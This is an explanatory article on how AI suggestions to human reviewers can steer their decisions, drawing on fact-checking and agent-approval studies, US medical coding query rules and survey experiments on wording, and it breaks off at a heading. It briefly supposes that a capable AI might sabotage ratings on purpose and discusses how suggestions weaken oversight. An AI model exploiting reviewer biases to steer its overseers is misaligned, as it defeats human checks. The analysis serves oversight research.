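# AI suggestions to human overseers: when they inform and when they steer

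## What is an AI suggestion to a human overseer, and how can it distort the check?

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that a person, called the reviewer or overseer, looks at what the system has produced or is about to do and can refuse it. Reviewers now do much of this work with AI help because the material is long or technical, or there is too much of it. A suggestion is anything an AI shows a reviewer that bears on the decision, such as a verdict, a proposed label, reasons, quoted evidence, a summary, or a request for permission. Some suggestions supply facts the reviewer lacked, while others push the reviewer towards an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because both can raise the reviewer's score.

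In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited people online to judge whether single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. Raters could search the web. In some versions of the experiment, they also saw an AI fact-checker's searches, quotations from web pages, argument about each claim, rating of the sentence and confidence figure. Raters knew that the AI's rating could be wrong.

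The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and unaided raters were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the raters 71.3%. Those 280 are the sentences for which it makes sense to pay human raters, and a rater who copies the AI's rating on them makes the result worse.

### Where reviewers meet suggestions

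Developers train and test models on ratings like these, so whatever distorts the ratings can distort later models too. In data labelling, which is a similar task, a model fills in the label ("abusive comment", "cyclist") and a person corrects it where necessary, so disagreeing takes effort that agreeing doesn't, even before the person has thought about the content.

Doctors sign AI-drafted replies to patients. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 such drafts, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). This was a small simulation, and practice may differ. In the live pilots that *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers, clinicians seldom used AI drafts and nearly always had to edit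 the ones they did use.

Agents are AI programs that carry out a task in many steps on someone's computer. The usual safeguard is to ask the user for approval before each risky step. Even a bare request is a suggestion, since the agent has already picked this command over the alternatives. People tend to click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or change a file but reject 39% of its plans. The 97% does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Plans also differ from commands, since a user can dislike a plan without finding anything dangerous in it. Still, the gap shows that these users are capable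 of refusing.

### What the check is for

The check is worth having because the reviewer can disagree with the AI. A reviewer who accepted everything would deliver exactly what the AI produced, but later and at greater cost. The reviewer's contribution is the number of AI errors they catch minus the number of good outputs they wrongly reject. To catch an error, the reviewer has to be right where the AI is wrong, so the two must fail on different cases.

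There may be few cases where the AI is wrong and the human is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared over 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the items, so always choosing the correct side when the two disagreed could have added about nine percentage points to the AI's accuracy of 68.9%. The best practical rule for combining their answers, which relied on how confident each side was, added 0.4 points. The study tested lay people and one model, and experts might well be able to correct more of the AI's errors.

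A suggestion can make overseers more accurate without making them much better at correcting the AI. When Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from items where the AI was right, so people were mostly adopting correct answers that it would have given without them. On items where the AI was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

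Jain and colleagues give two reasons for keeping people involved in oversight: AI ability is uneven, so a system that is better overall can be unexpectedly worse on some problems, and a capable enough system might sabotage the ratings on purpose. Both reasons call for a reviewer who doesn't make the same errors as the AI. If accuracy on today's cases were all that mattered, deferring to an AI that is the better judge would often be fine, and the case for deferring gets stronger as models improve. But then there would be no reason to keep a reviewer who only copies the AI.

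### The biases, and the two ways to misplace reliance

Anchoring is the tendency of a first value or answer to pull later judgement towards it. For example, a pathologist who would have estimated that 40% of the cells in an image were tumour cells might write 65% after seeing the AI's estimate of 70%. Non-numerical answers can also act as anchors. Participants in the two-answer experiment stuck to the first answer on the screen and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

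Framing is the effect of describing the same facts in different words. "Tidy up unused files" and "permanently delete 212 files" can both be requests to approve the same command.

Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs. A rater who has read the verdict "accurate" looks for a web page that agrees, finds one, and stops. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a pattern like this. After researching an AI's answers online for about 20 minutes per question, participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

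All of these would occur whoever made the suggestion. Automation bias is specific to machines. It is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an AI summary of a contract leaves out a penalty clause and the reviewer never looks for one. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor drops a correct diagnosis for the AI's incorrect one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured errors of commission. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI's estimates in view. Experts gave up a correct judgement of their own for an inaccurate one from the AI at a rate of about 7%.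 The categories overlap, and one bad acceptance may involve several of them. Some researchers, for example, count anchoring on a machine's output as a form of automation bias.

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe results without specifying their cause. Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice when the reviewer would have done better alone. For example, a rater lets a mistaken date pass because the panel shows "accurate", though they would have found the error without it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. For example, a rater marks a true sentence as false although the AI had rated it correctly. Human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, calls these misuse and disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

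The words "would have done better alone" matter in the first definition because people also make mistakes without AI. Where the AI fact-checker was wrong, unaided raters were right only 61.5% of the time. They got more than a third of those cases wrong without seeing a suggestion, so it would be unfair to blame the suggestion for all the errors raters make with one. Over-reliance is the excess above that baseline, and measuring the baseline requires having people do the task unaided.

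### How good is the evidence on automation bias?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the broadest recent survey, written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 governments and international organisations. Older evidence comes from aviation and monitoring work without AI, where people missed what the automated system failed to flag and also acted on its bad advice. Bengio and colleagues find automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and they think the evidence for generative AI has grown since their previous edition in January 2025. They also cite an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions shifted towards the model's.

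In a randomised experiment on AI-assisted labelling with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI, though neither factor bears on whether the suggestion was right.

Automation bias seems to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. Bengio and colleagues give no single figure for its strength, and it's doubtful that one exists. Several of the remedies they list, such as holding people more accountable, come from research that didn't involve AI. Researchers have little access to records of real use, and few studies follow people over time.

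A later review of AI support for physicians, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), is more guarded. It found experiments in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was incorrect. But the evidence of harm came from single studies or from designs with known weaknesses, and in Sánchez's judgement it does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians received reports prepared by an AI. A classifier could barely do better than chance at telling their notes from those of physicians without the reports, and the trial found no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the reports wholesale, but weaker evidence that the reports did not change a handful of decisions, which such a test could easily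 miss.

Automation bias occurs in several settings but is not inevitable in any of them. We therefore need a criterion for judging, case by case, whether a suggestion has done harm.

### Informing and steering

A suggestion informs if it improves the reviewer's ability to tell right cases from wrong ones. It steers if it moves the reviewer towards an answer without improving that ability. Many suggestions will do some of both.

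An invented example shows the difference between informing a reviewer and steering one. An AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A reviewer checks them under three conditions: with nothing added, with the remark "this answer has passed a check" on every answer, and with the relevant passage from a source next to each answer.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
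|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 12 | 16 | 76 |
| Same remark on every answer | 6 | 4 | 82 |
| Source passage | 15 | 12 | 83 |

The remark raises the reviewer's accuracy by six points. Yet it was identical on all 100 answers, so it cannot have helped anyone tell one from another. It made the reviewer less willing to reject anything, and since most answers were right, that paid off. Half of the errors the reviewer used to catch now get through. The source passage yields almost the same total, but here the reviewer catches more errors and throws out fewer good answers. The remark steered and the passage informed, and the accuracy column would never have revealed it. (Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology, has separate measures for the ability to discriminate and the willingness to reject.)

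In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them discuss the questions with a chatbot whose initial answer was right three times out of four. Accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but copying the chatbot's initial answers would have scored 75%. Participants moved towards the chatbot's initial answer even when it was wrong, though less far than when it was right. For someone who started at 50% confidence, the average shift would raise confidence in that answer to about 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. This difference suggests that the conversations informed people somewhat, although part of it arose because the chatbot sometimes argued for the correct answer after starting with the wrong one.

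Good evidence ought to change a reviewer's mind, so a change of mind is not by itself a sign of steering. Rosbach and colleagues point out that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. People on average move only about 30% of the way, so many of them change their minds too little. A suggestion can also do damage without changing any answer, because a reviewer whose first hunch it matches may stop searching before finding out that the hunch was wrong.

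A true suggestion can still distort the check. A reviewer who accepts a true verdict without looking at the evidence would have accepted a false one too. True statements can also mislead when others are left out. The quotations in the fact-checking experiment were verbatim from web pages, but Jain and colleagues still warned raters that the evidence might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. Three genuine quotations supporting a sentence do not help much if the AI has left out a fourth source that refutes it.

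A designer can steer reviewers by accident, for example through the order of two buttons. Whether an influence deserves the harsher term "manipulation" is a separate question. Steering also differs from leading, which is a feature of wording. A leading question signals which answer is wanted, and medical coding staff work under rules against putting such questions to physicians. A leading question can be recognized by reading it, but steering shows only over a run of cases, because a single correct acceptance looks the same whether the reviewer checked the answer or copied it. To detect steering, someone has to include answers they know are wrong among the cases.

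## What do medical coding rules forbid in a question to a physician?

Medical coders in the United States have spent more than two decades working out what makes a question leading. A coder has usually read the record and formed a view before writing to the physician, and the coder's employer may earn more from one answer than another. The physician is busy and settles the matter by signing. An AI that asks a reviewer to approve its work is in a similar position to the coder.

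### Why coders ask, and why they might lead

Coders turn a patient's record into the standard codes that go on a bill. Physicians write for other clinicians, so a record often contains all the evidence for a diagnosis but not the wording a code requires. The coder may not infer the diagnosis. If a record shows a haemoglobin of 10 g/dL, the coder can't code anaemia until a clinician legally responsible for the diagnosis writes "anaemia". So the coder, or a colleague in clinical documentation integrity (CDI), who works to keep records complete and accurate, sends the clinician a question called a query. Cheryl Ericson, a CDI specialist who has contributed to several of the profession's guidelines, argues in ICD10monitor's *Common Myths Associated with Multiple-Choice Physician Queries* that physicians often don't know the coding terms and that a query simply supplies them.

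A physician's answer can be worth a lot of money. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people entitled to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, and pays more for sicker members. It judges how sick they are partly from the diagnoses clinicians report, and a more severe diagnosis generally brings a higher payment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Complete Health to Pay $14,100,000*. Some medical groups receive a percentage of the insurer's payment, so they share the insurer's incentive to have more severe diagnoses reported.

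Hospitals can gain from extra diagnoses too. ACDIS's *Hospital settles allegations of False Claims Act violations related to malnutrition and leading queries* reports that Good Samaritan Hospital in Maryland paid nearly $800,000 over allegations that it had added malnutrition to patients' diagnoses to raise its payments, partly through leading queries. The hospital denied the accusations. Diagnoses also affect quality scores. For example, if pneumonia was already present when the patient arrived, it doesn't look like a complication of the hospital's care. A coder may therefore know which answer the employer would prefer.

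### The rules and their examples

Two professional associations issued the current rules, *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice (2026 Update)* (2026), in August 2026 to replace their 2022 update. One is AHIMA, the American Health Information Management Association, and the other is ACDIS, the Association of Clinical Documentation Integrity Specialists. The rules therefore come from the professions that write the queries. They are professional guidance, which the two bodies describe as "not legally binding or prescriptive".

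A query titled "CDI provider query - respiratory status" is acceptable, but one titled "Query for acute hypoxic respiratory failure" is not, because the title suggests a diagnosis before the physician has seen any evidence. The query also may not mention how an answer would affect payment or quality scores, or whether it would help prevent an insurer from denying the claim.

The query next presents clinical indicators, which are findings in the record that give grounds for the question. The coder should note where in the record each one appears and must not interpret it. For example, the coder writes "heart rate of 120", not "tachycardia", the medical word for a fast heartbeat. "Tachycardia" is a clinical judgement, even though any physician knows that 120 is fast, and a physician who reads it in the query may assume that a colleague made that judgement. Coders may quote the physician's colleagues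 word for word, as long as they give the source.

Leaving out evidence can also lead a physician, so AHIMA and ACDIS forbid query templates that select or omit findings in a way that could influence the answer. An auditor can't check compliance from the query alone and has to look in the record for findings the coder left out.

Coders should write queries in plain text, without bold type, underlining, colour or arrows. If the laboratory system printed an abnormal result in red, the red may stay. A query may include the official criteria for a diagnosis, such as the stages of kidney disease, preferably at the end and with nothing highlighted.

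Most queries are multiple choice. Every diagnosis offered needs support from findings in the record, so a query about a low sodium level of 122 may not offer hypernatraemia (high sodium). The physician must also be able to give a different answer, usually through an option such as "Other (please specify)". Coders may add "unable to determine" or "not clinically significant", but in most multiple-choice queries they don't have to.

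A coder may ask a physician a yes/no question only about a diagnosis that is already in the record. For example, a coder may ask whether a documented pneumonia was present on admission, whether the treating physician agrees with a pathologist's finding of cancer, or whether a documented urinary infection came from the patient's catheter. A coder may not list symptoms and ask "Does this patient have sepsis?" if no clinician has written "sepsis" in the record. If the physician answered "yes", the bill would include a diagnosis that the coder had thought of and the physician had only agreed to.

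The rules on new diagnoses have loosened. In 2008 AHIMA called it inappropriate for a query to introduce any information not already in the medical record. By 2022 the two bodies had agreed that a new diagnosis on a multiple-choice list does not count as new information if the query cites findings that support it. This makes queries more useful, because a coder can now name a condition that the physician forgot to write down. However, the protection against leading queries now depends heavily on which findings the coder chooses to cite.

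Coders may look at earlier visits for context, such as a patient's usual kidney function, but they may not search old records for diagnoses to bring forward when nothing in the current visit prompted the search. Such unprompted searching is known as mining.

The last rule covers repeated queries. Under the 2022 text, coders broke the rules if they kept sending the same query until they got the answer they wanted. The 2026 text defines a violation by "intent and pattern, not by number alone". Repeating a query is a violation when the purpose is to pressure the physician or get around an earlier answer, and legitimate when new clinical information has come in. The old rule could prohibit innocent follow-ups. But intent is hard to audit, and a physician who gets the same question twice may conclude that the first answer was wrong, whatever the coder meant.

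### Rewriting a leading query

The *Journal of AHIMA* printed an example of a query that breaks the rules. A patient comes in with an acute gastrointestinal bleed, the haemoglobin falls from 12 to 7.5 g/dL, and staff transfuse two units of red blood cells. The physician's discharge statement mentions only "anemia". The query lists these facts and asks whether the anaemia can "be further specified as an acute blood loss anemia", with a line to mark for "Yes".

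All the facts in the question are true, and it doesn't mention money, but it names a single diagnosis and asks the physician to agree. A coder could make it comply with the 2026 rules in five steps.

1. Give it a neutral title. "CDI provider query - anaemia" is fine because the physician has already used that word. "Query for acute blood loss anaemia" would not be.
2. Take the facts out of the question and list them separately, each with its place in the record.
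3. Add whatever points to another explanation. In this version, suppose that a blood test also found low ferritin, a sign that the body is short of iron.
4. Replace the yes/no question with one that names no answer.
5. Offer each diagnosis that the findings support, and let the physician reject them all.

With invented dates and an invented ferritin result, the new query might read:

> CDI provider query - anaemia
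>
> "Acute gastrointestinal bleed" (admission note, day 1). Haemoglobin 12 g/dL (laboratory, day 1) and 7.5 g/dL (laboratory, day 2). Transfusion of two units of packed red blood cells (nursing record, day 2). Ferritin 8 ng/mL (laboratory, day 2). "Anemia" (discharge summary, day 5).
>
> Please clarify the type of anaemia:
>
> - Acute blood loss anaemia
> - Iron deficiency anaemia
> - Acute blood loss anaemia and iron deficiency anaemia
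> - Other (please specify)
> - Unable to determine

For many patients with a bleed like this, the physician would answer both versions the same way. The rewrite matters when the patient has low iron, because the first version gave the physician no reason to consider that possibility.

### Prompts, nudges and text drafted by AI

In 2022 AHIMA and ACDIS already counted prompts, nudges and alerts as queries if they served the same purpose. The 2026 text has a much longer section on technology and covers large language models that draft or deliver queries, and software that prompts physicians during a visit or checks the record for gaps afterwards.

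Under this section, a message is a query if it presents a physician with a specific diagnosis or documentation option for a specific patient's visit, whatever its label or place on the screen. The rules therefore cover a box in one patient's chart that reads "Consider chronic kidney disease, stage 4." They don't cover reference information that does not direct the physician towards an answer for a particular patient, such as a page of kidney disease stages that any physician can look up.

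Some cases fall between the two, such as a panel that shows the general criteria for malnutrition, but only in the charts of patients who have lost weight. It doesn't name an answer, but a physician could easily guess why it appeared. AHIMA and ACDIS want organisations to treat doubtful messages as queries, so the rules would probably apply to this one.

Software has to meet the same standards as a human coder. It must cite its findings or link to them, avoid leading titles and let the physician give another explanation. It should not prefill the answer field. Staff who are disappointed by a physician's answer to an automated query may not send a manual query about the same condition just to override that answer, unless there are new findings.

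People in the organisation are accountable for every query that goes out, including those that an AI wrote. If staff don't check each automated query before a physician sees it, the organisation should regularly audit the output afterwards. Organisations should not assume that a vendor's tool follows the rules, and coding and compliance staff must take part in choosing, configuring and monitoring it. AHIMA and ACDIS warn that a tool's settings, training data or design can bias its queries, including towards revenue over accuracy. Auditors should therefore look for leading language, badly sourced findings and skewed answer options. Staff who use the tools need training, and must still be able to tell a real gap in the record from a false alarm.

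Reviewing queries after the fact is the weaker choice, because physicians may have answered a leading template hundreds of times before an auditor finds it. Organisations are supposed to have a policy for queries that physicians have already answered, but they decide what it contains. The guidelines also set no sample size or tolerable error rate. An auditor who checks only the wording can tell whether the queries were leading, but not whether the resulting diagnoses were true.

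### Enforcement

A leading query is not in itself illegal. The government acts against the resulting bills, mostly under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from those who knowingly submit false claims. The queries matter in such cases because they were allegedly used to get false diagnoses into the record.

The largest of these cases involved Kaiser Permanente, a health group that runs both insurance plans and medical practices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022) alleges that Kaiser searched old records for diagnoses that would bring in money, then pressed physicians to add them to the notes of past visits. According to the complaint, this added roughly half a million diagnoses between 2009 and 2018, worth about $1 billion in payments.

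They quoted several of the queries. One, from 2012, told a physician that, based on a chest X-ray, "this patient has Atherosclerosis of Aorta" and asked for an addendum to "ADD the diagnosis". Another gave the same diagnosis in capital letters and continued, "If you do not agree, please provide me with your reason", so that another doctor could review the reason. Disagreeing therefore took more work than agreeing. In a third case, a physician had not replied to a query about cachexia, a wasting syndrome that comes with serious illness. A senior doctor asked again, mentioning that the diagnosis brought in "significant additional resources", and the physician added it two days later.

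Better wording would not have made all of these queries acceptable. The query in capital letters relied on an image from October 2012 to change the note of a visit in January 2013. Unless something in the January visit had prompted a search of earlier records, today's rules would not allow a coder to send even a neutral query about the image.

The same U.S. Department of Justice complaint describes a patient who was 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighed 108 pounds. After a query, her physician added a diagnosis of obesity hypoventilation syndrome, a breathing disorder that occurs in people with obesity. A difference of medical opinion seems unlikely to explain this. The lawyers also alleged that queries often omitted information in the record that contradicted the diagnosis.

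In January 2026, Kaiser affiliates agreed to pay $556 million with no determination of liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The company admitted no wrongdoing and said the case was about how to interpret Medicare's billing requirements, KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* reports. It's also unclear from the case how much the wording of the queries mattered, because even a neutral query might have got the answer management wanted under the pressure the government described. The government alleged that Kaiser set targets for physicians, tied bonuses to those targets, and held "coding parties" where physicians worked through lists of diagnoses together.

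In a smaller case from 2026, Complete Health, a company that manages medical practices, agreed to pay $14.1 million. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in the *Settlement Agreement* that coders placed specific diagnosis codes in patients' electronic records as "suggestions" before a visit, when the physician had not yet decided anything. If the physician did not take them up, the coders allegedly followed with leading queries. Here too, there was no finding of liability. Under the 2026 guidelines, such a suggestion would itself be a query, since it offers a specific diagnosis for a specific patient.

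AHIMA and ACDIS intended the 2022 version of their rules for insurers and auditors too, including for decisions to refuse claims. They now state that the rules are not a basis for denying claims, and that a small slip, such as one missing date, does not make a query non-compliant if it meets the core requirements. The change benefits hospitals, but it is also defensible, because putting a word in bold in a query does not change whether the patient has pneumonia.

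### Does the wording change the answer?

No published experiment seems to have varied the wording of real queries and compared the physicians' answers. This is surprising, because the sums involved are large and organisations have to keep their queries on file.

Kaiser's staff apparently expected wording to matter. The complaint quotes internal communications in which they predicted that, without leading language, "the refresh rates will go down". At Kaiser, a refresh meant recording a patient's old diagnoses again for the current year. The staff had an interest in the result and gave no measurements to support their prediction. Even if they were right, a lower rate could mean that busy physicians were recording fewer false diagnoses, forgetting more true ones, or both.

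The closest experiment is *Effect of response format for clinical vignettes on reporting quality of physician practice* (Pham, Roy and colleagues, 2009). The researchers gave 350 rheumatologists at a French conference the history of an invented patient, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis who was about to start a drug that calls for tests beforehand, particularly for tuberculosis. They asked what the rheumatologists would check and randomly gave each of them open questions, a list of 35 correct items, or the same 35 items mixed with 38 plausible but wrong ones.

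| Answer | Open questions | Correct and wrong items | Correct items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all three mandatory checks | 50.4% | 84.0% | 95.0% |
| Gave the tuberculin skin test | 65.8% | 85.7% | 95.8% |

The lists also led some physicians to choose wrong answers. Among those whose list included wrong items, 40.3% chose a blood sugar test and 26.1% chose to consult a lung specialist, though nobody who answered the open questions had proposed either.

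Some of the gap between open questions and lists probably comes from people writing less than they know. About three quarters of the physicians given open questions wrote "tuberculosis" under tests without naming a test, and they may well have had the right one in mind. The physicians were also filling in a survey, with no real patient or money at stake, and they could tick many items, whereas a query normally calls for one answer. Still, the result is relevant to queries because seeing an item on a list made physicians more likely to choose it, whether it was right or wrong. A diagnosis named in a query may remind a physician of something true, or it may suggest something that the patient's condition doesn't support.

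The number of options can matter too. In a trial that Medical Economics (2025) reported, physicians choosing a treatment saw either one suitable alternative to the current plan or between two and four. Those who saw several were more likely to leave the current plan, and nearly twice as likely when that plan was to refill an opioid prescription. Treatment choices are different from diagnosis queries, but the trial suggests that a longer list is not necessarily more neutral. If queries work the same way, extra options might make physicians more willing to add something to the record.

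### One diagnosis and "other"

A multiple-choice query may offer a single diagnosis. In an example in the 2026 text, a patient with severe chronic lung disease is on continuous home oxygen, and the physician can choose between "Chronic respiratory failure" and "Other explanation of clinical findings (please specify)". The 2022 version of this example also offered "Chronic respiratory insufficiency".

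Ericson defends the practice in ICD10monitor by arguing that sometimes only one diagnosis fits. If the findings point to sepsis, no other reportable diagnosis means the same thing, and a coder who adds others to make the list look balanced offers conditions the patient does not appear to have. The survey of rheumatologists supports her on this point. Many respondents chose wrong items from the list, and including those items did not bring the answers back in line with what physicians wrote unprompted.

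It is harder to accept that "other" makes the query non-leading. If the diagnosis is not yet in the record, the rules forbid a coder to ask "Does the patient have chronic respiratory failure?" with boxes for yes, no and unable to determine. Yet they allow a list with the same diagnosis as the only named option. A physician who disagrees could simply tick "no" on the forbidden version, but on the permitted one has to think of another explanation and type it in. In the experiment on AI-assisted labelling, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and there is no obvious reason why physicians would behave differently.

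The permitted version's one advantage is that its question ("Please clarify the patient's respiratory status") doesn't assert anything, which seems a small gain when there is only one answer to click. The guidelines already allow coders to include "not clinically significant" or "unable to determine" as answers. It would be better to make these compulsory whenever a query names just one diagnosis, so that the physician could decline it with a click and the coder would not have to invent alternatives.

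### The order of the options

The 2026 text's two rules on the order of options are hard to reconcile. The general section on multiple-choice queries allows options "in any order", while the section on technology forbids software to use an order that directs the physician towards a preferred response. Yet AHIMA and ACDIS also state that automated and manual queries must meet the same standards.

They do not explain the difference, but each rule has sensible reasons behind it. Some option has to come first, and no order is obviously neutral. Even an alphabetical list would always favour the same diagnoses. Prescribing an order for every query would add work for coders and might not remove the bias. Software, however, can apply one ordering rule to thousands of patients. If that rule puts the best-paid diagnosis first, a slight influence on each physician could add up to a great deal of money.

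The objection is that a physician reads the list the same way whether a coder or software arranged it. People can favour the first answer they see, as participants did when an AI showed them its two most likely answers. A coder who always lists the most lucrative diagnosis first exploits this tendency just as software would. The general ban on suggesting a preferred response mentions emphasis, such as arrows and bold type, but not position. A broader ban on presenting answer choices so as to influence the physician ought to cover position, but it appears only in the section on templates.

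The most sensible reading is that the options can appear in any order, as long as nobody chose that order to favour an answer. This is fairly easy to check for software, because an auditor can count how often the best-paid option comes first across thousands of queries and compare that with chance. A single coder may write too few queries for this comparison to be useful.

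## What has survey research found about wording, order and pre-filled answers?

Survey researchers have run the kind of experiment that is missing for physician queries. They ask randomly chosen groups the same question with different wording or a different order of options, then compare the answers. Many of these questions ask for opinions, which have no correct answer, so the results show that wording changes people's answers but not whether it makes them more accurate. Experiments on estimates, and studies of clerks who check each other's work, more closely resemble reviewing an AI's output.

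Most of the famous experiments are old, and some were small. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 psychological effects, several of them about wording, with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They measured each effect by d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

### Allowing, forbidding and agreeing

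In 1941 Donald Rugg compared two questions about public speeches against democracy. Asked whether the United States should allow them, 62% of Americans said no, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Excluding people who had no opinion, the figures were 75% and 54%. Not allowing a speech means forbidding it, so the verb alone seems to have made the difference. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in American surveys in the 1970s and found the gap again, although fewer people opposed the speeches by then.

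Klein and colleagues report a d of 1.96 for this effect, against 0.65 in Rugg's data. A d of 1.96 corresponds to a gap of about 70 percentage points, which is hard to believe for a change of one verb. The way answers were scored may explain the gap. People who tolerate such speeches say yes to "allow" and no to "forbid", so comparing raw yes and no answers would show a huge difference even if the wording had no effect. Rugg's result and the later surveys are better evidence of the effect's size.

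*Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which covers four experiments with 1,008 German adults, traces the gap between "forbid" and "allow" questions to indifferent people, who say no to both because they want neither to forbid something nor to endorse it. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reaches the compatible conclusion that people bring similar attitudes to both questions but translate them differently into answers, and that neither question is more valid. If an AI asks about a borderline post on a website, a lukewarm reviewer may likewise say no to both "Should I remove this?" and "Should I leave this up?" What happens to the post then depends on which verb the designer chose.

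Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Schuman and Presser asked one random group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another whether they agreed with the reverse. About 60% agreed with the first statement and 57% with the second. The groups were alike, so apparently at least about 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given. This result supports the coders' rule against yes/no questions about new diagnoses, although Klein and colleagues did not test acquiescence.

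### The order of options and questions

People tend to favour the early options in a list they read and the late options in a list they hear. The usual explanation is that a reader thinks hardest about the first option and may settle for it if it is good enough, while a listener still has the last option in mind. Neither effect always appears. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues found that interviewers' pauses between and within sentences help explain why listeners favour the last option on some types of question and not on others. Overseers usually read AI suggestions on a screen, so they are more likely to favour the first option.

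Earlier questions can also change later answers. In a study that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published in 1950, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they had first said whether communist countries should let American reporters in. People who had claimed a right for their own side apparently felt they should grant it to the other. Klein and colleagues repeated the study, with North Korea as the other country in the American version, and found an effect size (d) of 0.30, somewhat larger than the original 0.16. The effect was too small to show up reliably in a single sample, and it reached statistical significance in only 36% of the samples.

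### Leading questions to witnesses

In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. For the others, they replaced "hit" with "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted". The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour for "smashed" and 32 for "contacted".

The students may only have adjusted a guess they were unsure of, without remembering anything differently. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment with 150 students, and a week after the film asked whether they had seen any broken glass, although the film showed none. Of the 50 students who had earlier read "smashed", 16 said they had seen glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked to estimate the speed.

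This experiment doesn't seem to have been replicated on the scale of Klein and colleagues' project, and the first version had only nine students per verb. Even in the "smashed" group, most people correctly said there was no glass. The result is still a reason to choose verbs carefully in an AI's summary of an incident, especially when the reviewer will decide from memory without going back to the recording.

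### Framing and anchoring

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

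The effect is real but smaller than it first looked. Klein and colleagues found an effect size (d) of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study. That is a gap of a little under 30 percentage points instead of 50. The effect did not differ detectably between people who took part online and in a laboratory, or between those in the United States and elsewhere.

In their best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up. The participant then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who got 10 and 45 for people who got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

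Anchoring produced some of the largest effects in Klein and colleagues' project. The anchor had a significant effect on all four questions in all 36 samples, with d between 1.17 and 2.42. Mount Everest, for example, is about 29,000 feet high. People who were told that it is higher than 2,000 feet guessed 11,800 feet on average, while those told that it is lower than 45,500 feet guessed 34,500.

The original experiment with these questions had an average d of 0.93. This is not strictly comparable with the replication's figure, because it is an average over 15 questions in a different design. People in the original also had to decide first whether the true value was above or below the anchor, whereas in the replication the researchers told them which it was. The anchor therefore became information from someone who presumably knew the answer, which may account for some of the increase.

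### Why an anchor pulls

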